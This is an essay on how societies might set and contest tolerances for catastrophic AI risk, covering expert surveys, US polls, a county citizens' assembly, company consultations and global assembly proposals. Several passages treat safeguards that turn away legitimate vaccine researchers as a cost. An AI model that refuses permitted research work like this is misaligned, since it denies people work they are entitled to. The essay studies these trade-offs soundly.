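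Price (2023), a philosopher, applies a similar principle to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. The managers could have set a strict limit on risk and still launched a dangerous spacecraft, because nobody with the power to stop the launch acted on the engineers' estimate.

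For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests a limit based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound". With 8 billion people alive, that limit allows 800 expected deaths, more than six times the number that Kent considered plainly unacceptable. Price also does not specify whether the limit covers one model, one year or the whole development of AI, which would be very different policies. Kent and Price both want more caution than the people they criticise, but an authority would set a very different limit depending on which of them it followed.

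### Who experts think should decide

Experts on AI policy mostly don't want to leave the choice to companies. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 of them in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements about several kinds of thresholds, including tolerances and capability thresholds, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

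| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. The experts worried a lot about conflicts of interest (+1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay within a limit (+1.44).

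The experts were less keen on hearing from the public. Input from academic institutions scored +1.43, from AI companies +1.12, from the people most affected by the risks +1.04 and from the general public +0.66. Some experts doubted that people without technical knowledge could give meaningful input. That is a good reason not to ask the public for the baseline success rate of a bioweapons attack, but a weaker reason not to ask how large an added risk they would accept, because technical knowledge does not settle that question.

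The experts didn't agree on any one way to justify a tolerance. They mildly supported using expert opinion (+0.63), limits from other industries (+0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (+0.59). They were neutral about matching the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). They were also neutral on whether exceeding a tolerance should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

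An open consultation ran on the website of OECD.AI, part of an intergovernmental organisation, alongside the expert survey. It attracted 45 people, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way of setting thresholds and eight stressed public consultation. Participants had to find the page, log in and write about topics such as computing power, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

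### What pollsters have asked the public

Opinion polls reach far more ordinary people, but the main American polls in 2026 asked about the pace of AI development. Hendrix collected the wording of five of them.

| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | The pace at which the use of AI is moving in the US | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
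| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | What companies should do, with options to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

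People who wanted companies to stop account for 18 of the 22 percentage points between the CBS and Quinnipiac totals. Quinnipiac's condition about safety made stopping sound temporary, which probably explains much of the gap. Opinion may also have shifted in the week between the two polls, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a trend in that direction in September.

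In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that few Americans would choose those leaders to decide how much AI risk they should accept.

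A Public First poll for *Politico* covered a different trade-off, between safer AI and US leadership in AI. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, 43% of respondents would accept the US falling behind other countries in AI for safer systems, while 37% would take the risk to keep the US in the lead. Sputnik is a weak source, and its Chinese paraphrase may have changed the question's meaning.

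None of these questions measured what probability of catastrophe people would accept. A respondent who wants companies to slow down might accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk or reject a 1-in-a-billion one. The polls therefore support stricter oversight, but a regulator could not derive an acceptable level of risk from them.

### Would the public's answer be too unstable?

If a pollster did ask for a number, critics could reasonably expect the answer to depend on the wording, given how much the answers about pace varied. Most people also have little practice with very small probabilities. Someone who finds a 1-in-100,000 risk acceptable might say the same about 1 in 10,000, although accepting the higher risk in the bioweapon example would cut the required blocking rate from 95% to 50%.

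Surveys about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe have produced very different answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for an audience at Harvard University, whose median answer was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the difference partly to the self-selected audience, the changed wording and the use of ranges instead of a free answer, and notes that AI had advanced a lot in the meantime. Both surveys asked what people expected, not what they would accept, but a poll on acceptable risk could run into the same problems.

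Experts' tolerances are not very stable either. The physicists who wrote of a comfortable margin withdrew the phrase after one critic's calculation, and xAI dropped its thresholds between a draft and the final document. Leaving the decision to a company does not make the tolerance more stable and mostly makes changes to it harder to see.

Setting the tolerance also requires less precision than it may seem. In the bioweapon example, a tenfold error in the tolerance has the same effect on blocking as a tenfold error in the baseline. If experts can only estimate the baseline to within a factor of ten, it makes little sense to reject a public judgement for being equally rough. But a judgement that changes by a factor of 1,000 when the question is reworded would be useless, so pollsters should test for this by wording the question in several ways.

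They could also ask about consequences instead of probabilities alone. Suppose stronger safeguards would cut the added risk of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, but would also refuse help to 1 in 20 legitimate vaccine researchers. People can discuss whether that is worthwhile without inventing a number. If most of them accept it, but reject a further tenfold cut that would turn away half the researchers, a regulator has learned roughly how much risk they will tolerate.

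### Would it be impossibly strict?

Accepting no risk of catastrophe, as many people might say they would prefer, could lead to more deaths than accepting a small risk. In the example, a tolerance of zero would stop the company from releasing the model, because no safeguard can guarantee that every group is blocked. Suppose the model would help develop medicines that save 5,000 people a year, but would add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Withholding the model would prevent 10 expected deaths a year but give up the 5,000 lives the medicines would save.

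So a question about tolerance has to mention benefits. The polls give some reason to think that people consider drawbacks when they are told about them. Support for safety was 86% when the drawback was slower development, but 43% when it was falling behind other countries. The questions differed in other ways too, but people who wanted zero risk regardless of the drawbacks would not answer this way.

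Regulators can also use two numbers instead of a single strict one. The British rules on radioactive waste required the risk from a disposal site to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, and the operator had to keep looking for improvements until the risk fell below 1 in a million. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured a similar arrangement for AI, with one limit above which a risk is unacceptable (+1.25) and another below which it needs no further safeguards (+0.91). Between the limits, a company would have to add safeguards unless their costs were grossly disproportionate to their benefits (+0.90). In the bioweapon example, the company would always have to block at least half of the groups, and would have to keep improving towards 95% unless it could show that this would turn away far too many legitimate researchers.

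Other industries already set very strict limits on risk. US aviation rules, for example, allow a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. At a discussion summarised in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants thought similar limits would be hard to set for frontier AI, because the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have caused few incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

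Kent faced the same objection when critics called his limits "impossibly Utopian". He answered that more research before the collider started could almost certainly have lowered the upper bounds on its risk, and that a policy that proved unworkable could be reconsidered. His answer is convincing for a collider, where delay means losing some knowledge of physics. For AI, delay might also mean going without medical treatments, and more research might show that the risk is higher than anyone thought.

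The public might then set a tolerance that no available model can meet. The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe, even spread evenly over a century, comes to about 1 in 2,000 per year. That is 50 times the stricter tolerance in the example, although it covers all future AI rather than a single model. If the estimate is even roughly right, an authority that applied a strict tolerance would have to stop a good deal of AI development. An activity's failure to meet a safety limit is not in itself a reason to relax the limit, even if companies call it unrealistic. People who want the benefits enough can knowingly choose a looser limit.

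The people polled in 2026 were all Americans, but a pandemic would reach everyone. A US legislature could bind US companies to a tolerance, but it could not claim that people in Kenya or Brazil had agreed to the risk. A published limit would still protect them better than an unstated one, because their governments could at least see the number and object.

A legislature or regulator is better placed than a pollster to make the final choice, because it can weigh the benefits, hear from experts and answer for the result. It should publish the tolerance separately from the estimates that experts use to apply it. If new evidence shows that attackers are ten times as likely to succeed as the experts had thought, the company then has to raise its blocking rate from 95% to 99.5% rather than quietly accept ten times the risk.

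## Company consultations and citizens' assemblies on AI

Before a legislature sets a limit on risk, it needs to know what residents would accept after hearing the evidence. Opinion polls can't show this, but a citizens' assembly might, because its members spend several days questioning experts and arguing with one another before they decide. AI companies have also consulted the public, often reaching far more people, but the company chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers.

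### From the lottery to the recommendations

Snohomish County, near Seattle, has about 870,000 residents. In spring 2026 it became the largest place in the United States to hold a citizens' assembly, and the first to hold one on AI policy, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Journalists had reported that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Two county councillors then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI.

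The organisers began with a lottery, mailing 15,000 invitations to people on voter and tax records, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a procurement company. They also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. From those who replied, they chose 40 who together resembled the county in age, gender, race and location.

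The second selection is necessary because people who answer such letters are not typical of the county. Suppose 450 people reply and 60% of them have degrees, in a county where only 35% of adults do. Drawing 40 names at random would produce about 24 graduates. To match the county, the organisers would draw 14 names from the 270 graduates and 26 from the other 180 people. This corrects only for characteristics the organisers measure. People who distrust the county too much to open its letters will be missing from both groups.

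KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the three weekends. Members first heard from specialists in technology, law and government, and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. On the second weekend members acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an AI operator that did not recognise the urgency. They then wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to annotate. On the third weekend they edited the proposals and voted anonymously.

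Of the 40 people selected, 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. The organisers paid them $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour. This is more than people usually get for speaking at a council meeting, but less than the state's minimum wage.

The members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. They wanted the county to tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system, and to have an employee check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and offer an appeal. They also wanted a permanent oversight board of experts, residents and county staff to classify systems by risk. The one proposal that won every vote was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

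A proposal needed 80% support to pass, or 24 of 29 votes. One proposal, that AI should be a tool for employees and not a way to replace a whole department, failed with 79%. If everyone voted, it got 23 votes, one too few.

Because the threshold is high, the council can be fairly confident that the approved proposals are popular, but shouldn't assume that the others are unpopular. If the members were a random sample of the county, a proposal that 60% of residents would support after the same three weekends would have had less than a 1% chance of getting 24 votes. But a proposal that 80% would support would have had only a 46% chance. The final report helps by separately listing the proposals that more than half the members supported.

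The assembly also discussed how much risk to tolerate. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an audited error rate above 15%, while some members thought 5% more appropriate. This shows that people without technical training can sensibly debate a numerical limit. But applying the same limit to every system would be a mistake, because a 5% error rate may be harmless in a tool that sorts emails and fatal in one that assists emergency operators. An oversight board that classified systems by risk could set different limits.

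### What the county controlled

Jessica Rhodes, a member who worked at an elementary school, complained that facilitators cut short discussion of the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on this in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. The organisers replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county directly controls. This is a fair point, because recommendations the council has no power to carry out would have achieved little. But it also made it harder for residents to raise their own questions than to answer the county's.

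The assembly's members could not question the county employees for whom they were writing rules. The county executive's office said it kept its staff away to protect the independence of the process. Several members objected, as did Nate Nehring, one of the councillors behind the assembly. The speakers did include the chief executive of Civic Marketplace and a city councillor who also worked for Dell. Commercial interests can threaten an assembly's independence as much as government staff can, and only the staff could have told the members some things about the county's software.

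The Snohomish County Council kept the final decision, and councillors had said they would consider turning the proposals into law. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the council had agreed beforehand to receive the recommendations officially and respond to them. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that assembly members presented their report on 8 July and the council formally recognised their work.

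There is no public sign so far that they have done so. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* announces a November event with both sponsoring councillors among the speakers. It describes what the assembly approved but mentions no new law. The council received the report only in July, so it is too early to call the assembly a failure. It has shown that residents can write usable rules, but not yet that an assembly can change what a government does with AI.

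### What AI companies have tried

Company executives already express views about how much risk the public should accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company believes the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice, and wants representative, transparent and accountable AI governance. Three leading companies have experimented with consulting the public, but none asked how much catastrophic risk people would accept.

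Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which ran that year's risk-ranking survey, to invite roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles. The company merged duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. The political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the standard model. This is evidence that public input need not make a model worse, although it concerns how politely and fairly a chatbot answers more than its most dangerous abilities.

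The exercise had a much smaller effect on the models that people use. Ovadya and colleagues report that one clause from it, which encouraged respect for disability rights, went into the training of a deployed model. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. By then the company had also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Their answers about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for are as useful for selling a product as for governing it.

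Meta's Community Forums are closer to a citizens' assembly. The company works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to recruit representative samples in several countries. Participants read briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums covered generative AI. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports 1,500 participants in total, while Landemore reports more than 1,000 in each.

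Siu, who helps to run the Stanford lab, found that participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies properly informed them. Meta could take this as a reason to disclose more, but it would still decide what counts as proper information. Ovadya and colleagues say the forums inform the company's policies and products, but neither Siu nor Landemore names a rule that Meta changed as a result. Unlike members of the Snohomish assembly, forum participants give their opinions in surveys after deliberating and do not draft rules together.

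In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. A grant programme can be worthwhile without changing the sponsor's policy, because others can use the tools. But this one did not give the public control over OpenAI, since the teams had no authority over the company's decisions.

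### How much power changed hands

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, published the best-known scale for judging such exercises, a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or cure them of their complaints. On the middle three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called "tokenism", people can hear and speak, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold real power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

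Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums fit Arnstein's description of consultation. The Snohomish assembly is closer to what she calls placation, in which citizens advise but the authorities judge the merit of their advice. Most participants seem to have valued the process, but that does not change its classification, because Arnstein was measuring how much power citizens had.

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels draw on Arnstein's ladder and the levels engineers use to describe self-driving cars. The scale runs from L0 to L5 and measures how far a "unilateral authority", such as a company or council, has handed over a particular decision. The county's debate about error rates can illustrate the scale.

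| Level | What the public process does | How it would work for a limit on software errors |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The county sets the limit itself |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Residents recommend 5%, and the county uses the advice as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The 5% limit takes effect unless the county vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The 5% limit takes effect if it is lawful and feasible |
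| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | Residents meet to set a limit whenever the county plans to buy a high-risk system |
| L5 | Also governs the process itself | Public bodies with checks on one another decide when residents meet and on what |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1 and describe Anthropic's exercise as arguably a move from L0 to L1. Anthropic would have reached L2 if it had decided in advance on its criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles. The Snohomish assembly also belongs at L1, even though its proposals read like rules, because nothing takes effect unless the council acts.

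Companies can choose to give up more power. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues rate at L4, although its advice on wider policy is only L1. Its members do not represent the public, which shows that a company can give up power without making its decisions more democratic. The framework therefore assesses the quality of a process separately from its power, including whether participants are representative, well informed and able to resist manipulation. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to the results of a bad process can do harm.

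It also matters who keeps the power that the public does not get. Snohomish residents can vote out their council at the next election, but if 29 people could overrule the council, voters would have no way to remove them. Users and neighbours cannot vote out Anthropic's or Meta's executives, so an L1 process is easier to defend for an elected council than for a company, though both score the same.

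### When participation is for show

Most participation in AI is consultative outside the large companies too. Fernando Delgado and colleagues, who reviewed 80 participatory AI projects in 2023, found that most consulted people on particular points and few gave them a say in what to build or whether to build it. For example, a project might ask applicants to help word a rejection email without asking them whether software should reject people.

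Emma Kallina and colleagues (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI, which recommended involving stakeholders in order to share power, anticipate risks and improve public oversight. They then surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed 10, and found that companies involved stakeholders mainly to make products more valuable to customers and to comply with rules. For example, a hiring software vendor with these priorities will talk to the recruiters who pay for its product, but may never speak to a job applicant.

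This evidence doesn't show that companies intend to deceive anyone. Talking to customers is good business, and a team with a deadline has little reason to seek out people who might object to the product. But a company can easily describe the same activity as public participation, and then it gains trust without sharing power. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can produce engagement without real influence unless an institution commits to the results.

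Motives are hard to prove, so it makes more sense to check whether a company said beforehand how it would use the public's answers, and whether it later published which ones it rejected and why. Anthropic went further than a publicity exercise required when it trained and tested a model on the public's principles. It then wrote its next constitution without a comparable exercise, so the public influenced one experiment and one clause but gained no continuing right to take part. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* seems about right in describing such company efforts as "promising, but constrained".

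### Could companies host a worldwide consultation?

In August 2026, Landemore proposed that the companies do the same on a far larger scale. She would prefer a global series of in-person assemblies, but thinks there may not be time. The chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach roughly a billion people a month, so these companies could put the same questions to much of humanity within a week. She would ask what people want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

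Her plan has three tiers. In the first, AI models would question people and combine their answers within months into a draft "constitution" that shows where regions disagree. In the second, participants would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies would meet, ideally alongside referendums, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the draft. If AI advanced too quickly for the later tiers to take place, the first would at least have produced a draft.

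Speed is an advantage, but a larger consultation is not always more accurate. Suppose a third of adults use chatbots, and 60% of users but only 30% of non-users would allow AI to make medical decisions. Overall support would be 40%, but a consultation of users alone would put it at 60%, whether it reached 1,000 people or a billion. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The second and third tiers are meant to make the correction here, but the people who write a first draft usually have a lot of influence over the final one.

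The models that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. People could not easily check the summary by hand. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 81,000 interviews would take one person almost seven years of full-time work to read. Landemore suggests that several models could debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models. Independent researchers could provide a better check by reading a random sample of the answers and comparing it with the summary.

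A company that hosts the consultation also controls its agenda. It can ask what people want from AI with little risk to its business, but it could lose billions by asking whether it should stop training larger models. The organisers of the 2023 risk ranking had much less at stake, and they still removed a statement against "dabbling in AI". Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not end up owning the process, but by then people would have spent months answering questions the companies had approved.

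Landemore does not expect the constitution to be legally binding. It would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts cannot enforce but governments and campaigners cite against violators. States and companies that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable arrangements for computing power. However, those penalties would most likely have to be imposed by the same companies and governments that the constitution is supposed to restrain. The declaration also took decades to gain its influence, while Landemore wants to start with chatbots because she thinks there may be only a few years to act.

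Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a permanent People's AI Constitution Council for the documents that guide models' behaviour. A permanent council could at least follow up if a company ignored its advice, which participants in a one-off consultation cannot easily do.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, called for something more independent, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to neither AI companies nor national governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), which they wrote with Andrew Sorota, had already argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI. The new essay adds an argument about why the AI race continues even though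 the heads of several leading companies say they want to slow down.

Each company fears that its rivals will not slow down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation at home. Landemore and Tang think this situation resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

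Some invented payoffs show why the distinction matters. Each number is what a developer gains from its choice.

| Game | Choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 6 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 12 | 6 |

In the stag hunt, slowing down is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to slow down too, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. Reliable information about the rival can therefore end the race without any punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer should race even if it is certain its rival will slow down, because racing yields 12 and slowing down yields 10. Only a change to the payoffs, such as a penalty, would help.

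Assurance gets harder as the number of developers grows. If six rivals must all slow down, a developer has to think each one about 92% likely to do so for the combined chance to reach 60% (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.6).

Landemore and Tang say that reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which could provide the verification. But the companies would hire these evaluators and write the thresholds they apply, so even an honest evaluator could fail to reassure a rival. If an evaluator truthfully reported that Anthropic's new model was below Anthropic's threshold, OpenAI still couldn't tell whether that threshold was as strict as its own, or whether the evaluator would have kept the contract after a less welcome report. The Chinese government would have even more reason for doubt.

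An independent assembly could fix part of this by choosing the evaluators and setting the thresholds. Its members, chosen by lottery, couldn't inspect a training run themselves, and it would still depend on companies and governments to give its evaluators access. The stag-hunt argument also doesn't show that the witness has to be a citizens' assembly. Rival governments might prefer a joint inspectorate that includes each side's own experts. The case for involving ordinary people has to rest on their claim to a say in risks they bear, and the game theory adds little to it.

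The game is a stag hunt only if the players think AI is dangerous enough. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10, while winning the race is worth 15 if all goes well and −100 if it ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% values racing at 5.8 (0.92 × 15 − 0.08 × 100), so it prefers the slowdown. A government that puts the chance at 2% values racing at 12.7, so it will race even if its rival has stopped. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone. Their proposal could work between governments that believe this, but assurance that a rival will slow down is not enough to persuade a government that doesn't.

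This is also the best way to judge whether the assembly needs binding power. If the players are in a stag hunt, the assembly doesn't need the power to punish them, because they will want to follow a pace they can trust others to keep. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, an assembly with no power over companies will probably achieve no more than Snohomish County's has so far.

Governments might also object to the membership. If seats were allocated by population, a 200-person global assembly would have about 36 members from India, 34 from China and 8 from the United States. The US government might well refuse to let such a body set the pace for American companies, and the Chinese government might not let 34 randomly chosen citizens say what they think. Giving the two countries more seats would make their cooperation more likely but the assembly less representative of the world's population.

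The organisers would have to decide how broad the agenda should be. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, doubts that AI safety would come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. The contributor also imagines a world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s that declared air pollution urgent and climate change a problem for later, giving people an excuse to ignore climate change as the evidence grew. A remit about the pace of frontier AI would ensure that members discussed safety, but it would also steer them towards one concern, much as the facilitators in Snohomish steered members away from data centres. Letting members add topics and reconvening the assembly every year or two would reduce both problems. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that, for faster decisions, an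 assembly could set limits in advance within which officials may act in an emergency.

### The Citizens' Track campaign

Some supporters of assemblies are starting with existing institutions. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, though with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat.

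In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper, as well as recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. Local groups would have more control over the agenda than participants in a company's consultation, and could raise issues such as data centres without asking a facilitator's permission.

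A place in the UN dialogue would give these groups a hearing with governments, but the dialogue, unlike a national legislature, cannot order a company to do anything. A legislature could keep its power and still promise, before an assembly met, to vote on each of the assembly's recommendations by a fixed date.

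## Ways for outsiders to contest a company's risk decision

A legislature may vote down an assembly's recommendations, and a company that asked only for advice can ignore it. People who think the resulting decision is dangerous then need a way to challenge it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that AI companies have neglected this part of democracy. The companies' experiments draw mostly on theories of deliberation, in which people reason towards agreement, and Cohen and Suzor want them to allow for organised disagreement as well.

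### Why deliberation is not enough

Cohen and Suzor think deliberation leaves people out in ways that the participants can't correct, though they don't object to deliberation itself. The people a general-purpose model affects keep changing as new uses for it are found. An assembly that met before landlords used chatbots to vet tenants would have had little reason to invite tenants. Its members could only have guessed what tenants would want, and nobody had authorised them to do so.

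Organisers can also shut out people's concerns through their control of the agenda, which limited discussion of data centres in Snohomish County. Even a genuine consensus can mislead, because some people may have agreed only after more confident speakers wore them down.

Majority voting, which the 2023 risk ranking used, can overlook a threat that affects only a few people. Some technologists favour quadratic voting, which lets people show how much they care by casting several votes on the same issue, with each extra vote using more credits than the last. This can help a minority that cares strongly outvote an indifferent majority, but not a determined one. Suppose each person has 100 credits and n votes use n² credits. If 10 people cast 10 votes each and 90 indifferent people cast one each, the 10 win by 100 to 90. If the 90 instead care enough to spend 4 credits on two votes each, they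 win by 180 to 100.

A right to challenge a company's risk decisions gives people who were excluded from making them another chance to influence them. It may also help people who never use it, because a company that expects a challenge has a reason to check its work. This effect is plausible, but Cohen and Suzor give no measurements of it, and they describe their proposals as tentative.

### Outputs, designs and risk decisions

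Most existing procedures let one person contest one output. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which the person learns of the decision and her right to contest it, receives an explanation, and can start a review. A job applicant rejected by hiring software could use such a procedure.

One applicant's appeal would do little for anyone else. In the hiring example, the software wrongly rejected 56 qualified applicants with career gaps. If a tenth of them appealed and all won, about six would get interviews and 50 would not, and the software would treat next year's applicants the same way. None of the six would learn from her own case that the error rate for applicants with career gaps was twice the normal rate.

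Contesting a system's design can fix a pattern of bad decisions. The legal scholar Marco Almada defines "contestability by design" as building systems so that users and third parties can obtain human intervention in an automated decision. He also wants people to be able to contest the assumptions behind a system while its builders are still working on it. A carers' charity could then object to a vendor's plan to train recruitment software on old hiring records before the vendor had built anything. Kars Alfrink and colleagues identify what contestability requires at each stage, from the business case and the choice of data to monitoring after release.

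A risk decision is the choice to accept the remaining danger and go ahead. Suppose a frontier model refuses to answer a vaccine researcher's question. If she appeals, she is contesting an output. If her university complains that the filter blocks 1 in 20 of its researchers, it is contesting the design. A group that thinks the company should not release the model, however good its filter, is contesting the risk decision. That decision affects the most people, but nobody notifies them individually, so they depend on public notice.

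### What outsiders need

Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for public contestability, the first of which is the capability to organise. Individuals rarely have the time or technical knowledge to challenge an AI company, but a group can pool money and compare experiences. Groups had several channels for contesting Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Complaints, social media campaigns, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission exposed its errors and illegality, along with press coverage that began with a whistleblower. However, several of those channels existed because a government ran the scheme. People with similar complaints about a private company often depend on personal contacts or a public scandal, and companies give more attention to groups that bring in revenue.

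The second condition is separation of powers, which means that several people or bodies can check one another and none can act without giving reasons. In some pharmaceutical companies, for example, a production manager needs the chief executive's signature to overrule a quality controller's adverse finding. A similar rule in an AI company would require the chief executive's signature before a product team could overrule its safety testers, so outsiders would know whom to hold responsible.

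OpenAI's 2023 crisis shows why the formal power to remove a chief executive is a poor substitute for explaining smaller disagreements as they arise. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which had no practice of giving such explanations, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Investors and staff objected, he returned, and most of the board resigned. Cohen and Suzor fault the board for failing to give clear and persuasive reasons.

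Outsiders also need information that the company does not control. When social media platforms set up archives of political advertisements, the contents influenced what journalists covered during elections. The information was true, but the companies had chosen which parts of it were easy to find. Cohen and Suzor recommend independent auditors who sell no other services to the company and rotate periodically, public databases where anyone can report an incident, and a right to request documents on public-interest grounds. Companies could still withhold trade secrets but would have to justify doing so.

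### How to challenge a risk report

An invented risk report illustrates these conditions. It lists the threats a company considered, concludes that a new model is below the threshold for biological weapons, and explains why the company will release it. In the main trial, 5 of 25 novices completed a stand-in laboratory task using only the internet, and 7 of another 25 did so with the model. The report finds no significant difference between the groups.

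A union of water engineers might notice that the report covers attacks on power grids but not on water treatment plants. The union could point this out without knowing anything about the model, as long as it could see the list of threats.

A statistician could object that the trial was too small. If the model doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 25 people in each group would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The company would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance. Outsiders need the group sizes to make this objection, so they can't make it if the company publishes only the phrase "no significant difference". The group sizes are of no use to an attacker.

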